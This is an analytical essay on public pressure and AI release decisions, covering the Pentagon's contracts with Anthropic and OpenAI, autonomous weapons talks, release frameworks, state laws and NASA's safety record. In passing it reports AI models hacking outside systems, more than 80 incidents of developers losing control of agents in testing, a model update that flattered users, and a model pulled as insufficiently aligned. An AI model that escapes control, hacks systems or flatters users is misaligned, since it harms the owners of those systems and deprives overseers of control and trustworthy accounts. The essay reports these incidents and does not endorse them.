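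In March the military was still using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran, according to a Washington Post report quoted in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that by September the military had moved about 90% of its classified work to other companies' models, according to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of technology. Palantir's Maven software, which had used Claude, had switched months earlier. This was the second time Maven had continued after losing a supplier over the ethics of its use.

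Michael said the change had "been great" and that people using Maven preferred newer versions of ChatGPT, though he was defending his own department's policy. He also said relying on one company's model had been a mistake. If the Pentagon keeps several suppliers ready, the next company to refuse will have even less influence over it.

### OpenAI's agreement

Within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon to work on classified networks. The two sides had been preparing for some time. Contract papers obtained by The Intercept (*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026) include a document of 6 February in which OpenAI accepted an expanded version of its 2025 contract. It signed the classified-network agreement on 27 February.

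Altman admitted the next day that the deal "was definitely rushed, and the optics don't look good" (Fortune, 2026). On Monday 2 March he wrote that the company "shouldn't have rushed" to get the deal out on Friday. He said OpenAI had been trying to calm the dispute, but "it just looked opportunistic and sloppy" (FOX 10 Phoenix, *OpenAI revising Pentagon contract; CEO Altman admits 'sloppy' deal*).

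The Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic had created a crisis, and OpenAI had a commercial reason to act while its main rival was losing a customer. Altman's explanation that he wanted to calm things down is compatible with both the crisis and the commercial motive. OpenAI was not rushing in response to criticism that it was late to military work, since nobody outside the government had been making that complaint.

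Customers reacted at once to OpenAI's Pentagon contract. On Saturday 28 February, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from the day before and new downloads fell 13%, according to Sensor Tower figures in eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. Uninstalls almost quadrupled, but from an ordinary day's total, which is small for an app with so many users. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reported that Claude became the most downloaded free app in the United States. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, publicly called the contract's extra restrictions "window dressing".

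By Monday night OpenAI had published new terms. The original contract let the Pentagon use the company's AI for "all lawful purposes" but ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The new wording, in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), ruled out intentional domestic surveillance, including surveillance using personal data bought from companies. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement before using OpenAI's services.

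The backlash very probably caused this change, since OpenAI had defended the original terms on Saturday and nothing else obviously relevant had happened by Monday. The change conceded little, however, because according to OpenAI the Pentagon already considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it.

The new clauses did not address autonomous weapons, the other half of the dispute with Anthropic. The contract bars OpenAI's models from independently directing such weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI argued that it had further protection because its models would run in data centres, whereas a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. That argument is weaker for a weapon that can receive its targets over a network.

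Critics also doubted the new promises on surveillance. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) that he was "not confident in the language at all". Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but other former officials shared his doubts. One thought the word "intentionally" would let the Pentagon excuse surveillance as an accident.

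Outsiders could not settle the matter by reading the contract. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) cited an Axios report that the revised agreement was still unsigned on 3 March. The papers The Intercept obtained in September included a clause asking for models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they would seldom turn down a military request. OpenAI said it had rejected the clause. A government lawyer first confirmed that the papers were the final contract and later said they were not. The government had blacked out the entire corresponding section in the version signed on 27 February.

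So public pressure changed some of OpenAI's published terms within three days. Whether it changed anything the Pentagon does is unknown.

### Replicator and the demand for drones

Officials and commentators complained that the United States was too slow to adopt military AI, especially in drones. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, or by August 2025 at the latest. She presented it as an answer to China's advantage in numbers.

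By then the Pentagon had fielded hundreds of systems, not thousands. The Wall Street Journal reported that some had proved unreliable and that others were too expensive or too slow to build in large numbers. The Pentagon moved the work to a new group within its special operations command. Hicks had publicly announced a deadline, but the pressure to meet it mattered less than factories and technical readiness.

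Hegseth himself complained about delay in July 2025, a month before Replicator's deadline. He wrote that rivals had "a head start in small UAS", the military's term for small drones, and promised American dominance by the end of 2027, according to Military Times' *Hegseth calls for extensive reforms to Pentagon drone-buying practices* (2025). He signed the order in a video filmed on the Pentagon's lawn, after a drone had delivered it. He was publicising his own department's lateness to put pressure on its officials.

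Fox News' *Hegseth tears up red tape, orders Pentagon to begin drone surge* reported that the order also gave boards that decide whether a drone may carry weapons 30 days to answer requests, and officials a week to certify batteries. Hegseth wrote that "our major risk is risk-avoidance". The 30-day deadline only removes idle waiting if a month is enough time for a proper check. If it is too short, soldiers could discover faults that the check missed, similar to the effect the FDA's deadlines may have had on some drugs.

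### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across all the armed services. A four-star officer, the highest peacetime rank, will lead it. In a memorandum signed the same day, he set a target of 1 October 2027 for establishing the command, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The US government's 2028 financial year begins that day, which suggests that the budget calendar influenced the choice.

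Battlefield experience and rivalry explain the autonomous warfare command better than press criticism does. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that Hegseth drew on "Ukraine's lesson" in his speech, which he took to be the need for a system designed to adapt quickly. In his memorandum, he argued that cheap, precise weapons built in huge numbers now threaten expensive ships, aircraft and vehicles, according to Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026).

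The order of events is better evidence of the Pentagon's reasons than Hegseth's words. Ryan points out in *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command* that Ukraine and Russia had both created separate drone forces before the United States announced its command. Complaints about delay could explain why the Pentagon hurried, but not why it chose an organisation like those already at war. According to National Law Review, a Senate committee had also proposed a similar command in its draft of the annual defence bill, so the idea had support beyond Hegseth's office.

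News coverage still contributed to the demand for drones. Reports and videos from Ukraine showed politicians and voters, few of whom would have read military assessments, what cheap drones could do to tanks. But the coverage mostly informed them about the war. Soldiers had already tested the drones in combat, as they had the mine-resistant vehicles in Iraq, and the demand for more was not based on impatience alone.

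### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Human Rights Watch, an international campaign group, called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons in a report of 19 November 2012. Two days later the Pentagon issued a directive requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive must have been in preparation well before the report appeared, so the report cannot have caused it. OpenAI's 2026 contract cites the directive's current version.

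In 2013 Human Rights Watch and other groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. That November, governments agreed to discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The talks were still going on in November 2026.

Before that month's conference in Geneva, the campaigners asked governments to spend one year negotiating a binding agreement, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Governments instead gave a group of experts two years to work on an international text and recommend whether it should be binding. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.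 The campaign called the result "watered-down". News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called it a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible.

The campaign had persuaded most governments. In a UN committee the month before, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations, according to the same report. But the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Campaigners therefore have to persuade the least willing governments, which are often those with the most to gain from the weapons.

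Earlier campaigns got results faster. Governments banned blinding lasers under the same convention in 1995, before any army had used them widely, but those lasers had limited military value. Campaigners against landmines began organising in 1992 and had a treaty by the end of 1997, after supportive governments gave up on consensus and negotiated elsewhere. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty. A similar agreement on autonomous weapons could come sooner than one in Geneva, but it would probably leave out the countries whose programmes most worry campaigners.

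No army is known to have postponed an autonomous weapon because of the campaign against such weapons. The campaign may have made some governments more cautious about what they build or admit to building, but this would be hard to detect because outsiders often cannot tell how much control a person had over a particular attack. The experts in Geneva have until late 2028 to finish their text. If the Pentagon keeps to its schedule, its Autonomous Warfare Command will have been operating for about a year by then.

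## Ways to protect a release decision from publicity

Public pressure works mainly by making decision-makers afraid of looking slow or reckless. An organisation can try to keep that fear out of its decisions by setting its release standard early, or by involving reviewers who have no stake in the launch. Neither helps much if the person under pressure can quietly ignore the standard or the reviewers.

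### Thresholds set in advance

A release threshold mainly helps a company withstand ridicule for delaying a model. If the model fails a test that the company chose a year earlier, the chief executive can explain the delay by pointing to the test. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for three kinds of ability: biological and chemical work, hacking, and improving AI. OpenAI promises to have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches High, and during development for a model that reaches Critical.

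OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff, reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee appoints the group's members and makes the final decision. Management can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. The chief executive, whom critics blame for a late launch, can therefore overrule the reviewers. Changes to the framework follow the same procedure.

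In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion, the risk it had rated medium for GPT-4o, from the framework it uses to measure risks. It argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The same update allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's. A rumour that a rival is ahead would not be enough. The clause is therefore narrower than Fortune (2025) reported when it described OpenAI as willing to consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. But OpenAI decides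 whether it has met most of the conditions, and having stricter safeguards than the rival is a low standard if the rival's are weak.

The framework's hardest test came in August 2026 with GPT-6 Astra. It required OpenAI to halt development of Critical models until it had specified adequate safeguards, but the 2025 text detailed safeguards only for High models, because OpenAI had expected to update it before any model became Critical. OpenAI therefore had to decide which safeguards were sufficient when it already had a model to release. It paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet its new security controls, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, it judged the safeguards sufficient.

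The threshold slowed the release, but OpenAI was late in deciding what would be sufficient for release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" even for High models.

OpenAI has since added earlier checks. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before it goes to customers. Early reviews are less exposed to publicity than a single review before launch, because few outsiders know about a model in training and nobody can criticize it for being late.

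Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives rivals an even larger role. The company had promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Time reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had replaced this with a promise to delay if it considers itself the leader of the AI race and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, argued that stopping would help nobody while competitors carried on. Anthropic also promised regular public reports on risk, with outside review of some.

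OpenAI's clause requires evidence of something a rival has released. Anthropic's depends on which company is ahead, which is harder to establish and is a weekly topic in newspapers. A company that constantly reads that it has fallen behind may come to believe it, and that promise would then not require it to delay.

### Independent review

An outside reviewer does not have to explain a late launch to customers. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine listed the executives as the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

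They agreed to four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they do not hack other systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

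The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to Business Standard, it also names no common auditor or standard testing method. It gives neither the auditor nor the board committee a stated power to stop a release. A company could still launch the morning after an auditor reported that its monitoring was broken, although its directors would then find it harder to claim ignorance.

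The board committee is probably the most useful protection against publicity, because directors can overrule a chief executive and are less involved in any one launch. But they also answer for the company's commercial success. The internal team offers weaker protection. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. An outside auditor can object more freely, but a company that chooses its own auditor can choose a lenient one.

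It is too early to know whether the accord will hold. Amodei called it only "a start", and its text leaves open whether the measures could become law. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Common standards would make it harder for a company to seek out a lenient audit.

### Disclosure and audit laws

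Three states have passed laws that make some of these duties compulsory for large developers.

| Law | Signed | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report before or with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
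| Illinois, SB 315 | July 2026 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as a milder successor to a bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the New York duties, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois audit rule.

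These laws make it riskier for a company to skip a test in order to keep a release date, though they do little to stop people mocking it for being late. The harm from a rushed test may appear months later or never, but a company that has to publish its procedure and follow it can face a penalty for skipping the test even if nothing goes wrong.

The company still writes its own procedure and can change it. California requires a developer that makes a material change to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company under pressure can still weaken its rules, but it has to do so publicly.

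SB 53 has already led to a dispute over whether a company followed its own rules. OpenAI published a framework in May 2026 under which it would give each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. In September the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused the company of releasing GPT-6 Astra and two earlier models without publishing any tiers. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework instead, but according to the Midas Project, that framework did not cover loss of control. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company of OpenAI's size, so any deterrent effect probably comes more from bad publicity than from the fine.

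California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the claims rest on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Many of the incidents may have been too minor to count as critical under SB 53. If the figures are right, they still support the case for outside audits, because investigators learned of about three times as many incidents as the public did.

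### Staged release and unannounced dates

A company can also reduce pressure without any outside body by releasing a model in stages. This shows that the model exists, which answers some complaints about delay, and limits the harm from a flaw. However, the company's executives can speed up the stages whenever they like. The GPT-6 Astra schedule for ordinary subscribers lasted only about a day, but at launch OpenAI restricted the model's strongest hacking abilities, the most dangerous part of the release, to testers. Few of the subscribers who complained needed those abilities.

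If a company keeps its release date private, outsiders have no date by which to judge it late. OpenAI wrote on 1 September that Astra would be available "soon" and released it two days later. It had announced no date for GPT-6.1 Astra either, so it had no launch event to cancel when it held the model back. But a private date can still create schedule pressure, since staff and investors may know it. A rival's launch can also make a company feel late even if it has promised nothing.

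When a developer keeps a launch secret, customers cannot plan for it. Software companies may also need time to fix flaws before a model that can find them becomes widely available. The developer could meet much of this need by announcing the conditions for release first and the date only after the model has met them. Customers would then get less notice, perhaps two weeks instead of three months, but the date would be more reliable.

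### Whether NASA's reforms lasted

NASA's record after the Challenger accident provides a longer test of such protections than any AI company's. The agency did not fly another shuttle for 32 months. It redesigned the booster joints under outside scrutiny, brought astronauts into senior management, and created a headquarters safety office whose head reported directly to the administrator. President Reagan also took most commercial satellites off the shuttle, which removed many of the customers waiting for launches. NASA abandoned its goal of 24 flights a year and never again flew more than eight in a year.

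These changes held up through at least one period of ridicule. In 1990, hydrogen leaks grounded the shuttle Columbia from May until December. That summer the press was also mocking NASA over the flawed mirror in its new Hubble telescope, but the agency kept looking for the leaks instead of launching.

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and struck its left wing. The shuttle broke apart on its return on 1 February, killing all seven people aboard. That August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had again been working under heavy schedule pressure. This time the pressure came from a fixed deadline of 19 February 2004 for launching Node 2, a connecting module that would complete the American core of the International Space Station.

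The station had gone billions of dollars over budget, and the White House and Congress treated the launch date as a test of whether NASA could manage the project. Managers received a screen saver that counted down the seconds to the launch. Headquarters officials saw the date as a useful management tool, but many shuttle workers told the investigators they felt pressure to meet it.

Foam from the same part of the tank had hit a booster on another shuttle in October 2002. Managers let flights continue while engineers studied the problem, and the study's due date slipped until after Columbia's launch. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for military pictures of its wing, but managers cancelled the request. The Board concluded that the Node 2 date had influenced many decisions before the flight, and might have subtly influenced how managers handled both foam strikes. It did not claim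 that Columbia would have survived without the Node 2 deadline.

The reforms of 1986 had weakened by then. The headquarters safety office had no direct authority over safety staff at NASA's centres, whose funding came from the programmes they were checking. Protection against ridicule also hadn't helped against a deadline set by the people who controlled the budget. The Board recommended a technical authority independent of the shuttle programme and a schedule that matched NASA's resources.

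In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both declined to approve a shuttle launch because foam might still break off the tank. Michael Griffin, the administrator, overruled them. He argued that if the shuttle was damaged, the crew could shelter on the space station, and that waiting would create worse schedule pressure before the fleet retired in 2010. The shuttle flew safely that July, though one success does not prove that Griffin was right. He had heard the objection and answered it in terms of risk, whereas before Challenger the engineers' objection never reached the officials with the final say.

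### What insulation shuts out

The main objection to all these safeguards is that outsiders are sometimes right. OpenAI's tests missed how much its April 2025 update flattered people, but users noticed within days. AIDS activists had to push the FDA to count the harm from delaying drugs. A company that ignored everyone outside its safety team would make fewer decisions out of embarrassment, but it would also repeat mistakes like these.

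Insulating a decision can even shut out an organisation's own staff. NASA's managers cancelled the request for pictures of Columbia's wing partly because it had not come through the official channel. Although that rule kept the process orderly, it deprived the managers of the evidence they most needed.

Shielding release decisions from public pressure also raises a democratic objection, because tests can estimate how likely a model is to cause harm but cannot determine how much risk the public should have to accept. A poll showing that most Americans want slower development is relevant to how cautious the rules should be, but not to whether a particular model has a flaw. The best time to consider such opinions is when a company or legislature sets the thresholds. If a company instead adjusts its standard at each launch, the people who are loudest at the time gain too much influence.

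### Admitting evidence but not embarrassment

A workable rule would be to judge a complaint by its content. The reviewer could ask whether the same information would change the decision if it had arrived in a private letter. A demonstration that the model can break into networks would pass this test, as would hospital records showing that patients are suffering because the model is unavailable, but an editorial calling the company timid would not. A rival's launch might even be a reason to wait longer, because users would have an alternative in the meantime.

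Before testing begins, a company could write down its estimates of the chance of a serious flaw, the harm it would do, and what users would lose with each week of delay. Anyone could submit evidence against these estimates. A reviewer not involved in the launch would check the evidence and record which estimates changed and by how much. The company would change the release date only if an estimate had changed.

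In the worked example, the developer tests for three weeks when users lose 1 unit for each week of waiting. Suppose critics say that users are losing 3 units a week, and the reviewer can confirm only 2. The third week of testing would save 1.25 units but lose 2, so the developer should release after two weeks. If the reviewer can confirm only the original 1 unit, the developer should still test for all three weeks, however harsh the coverage.

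OpenAI's framework already has a fast track for urgent new evidence of severe harm, but none for evidence that delay is hurting people. The framework's clause about rivals is a better model for changes in either direction because it requires the company to confirm the facts and announce the adjustment. An auditor could later compare the recorded reasons with the evidence.

Executives could still disguise embarrassment as concern for users. Requiring them to give a figure and a source makes this harder, but a determined chief executive could probably find a figure, so the reviewer needs the right to take a disagreement to the board before the launch.

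Public reaction can also cause harm, so the rule cannot exclude it entirely. If people lose trust in a vaccine and refuse it, some of them may die. When Italy's health minister feared unbearable pressure over the AstraZeneca vaccine, he should have considered a forecast of how many Italians would refuse it, but not his own discomfort. A good forecast might have favoured continuing to use the vaccine, since the suspension put off more people than the alarming news reports had.
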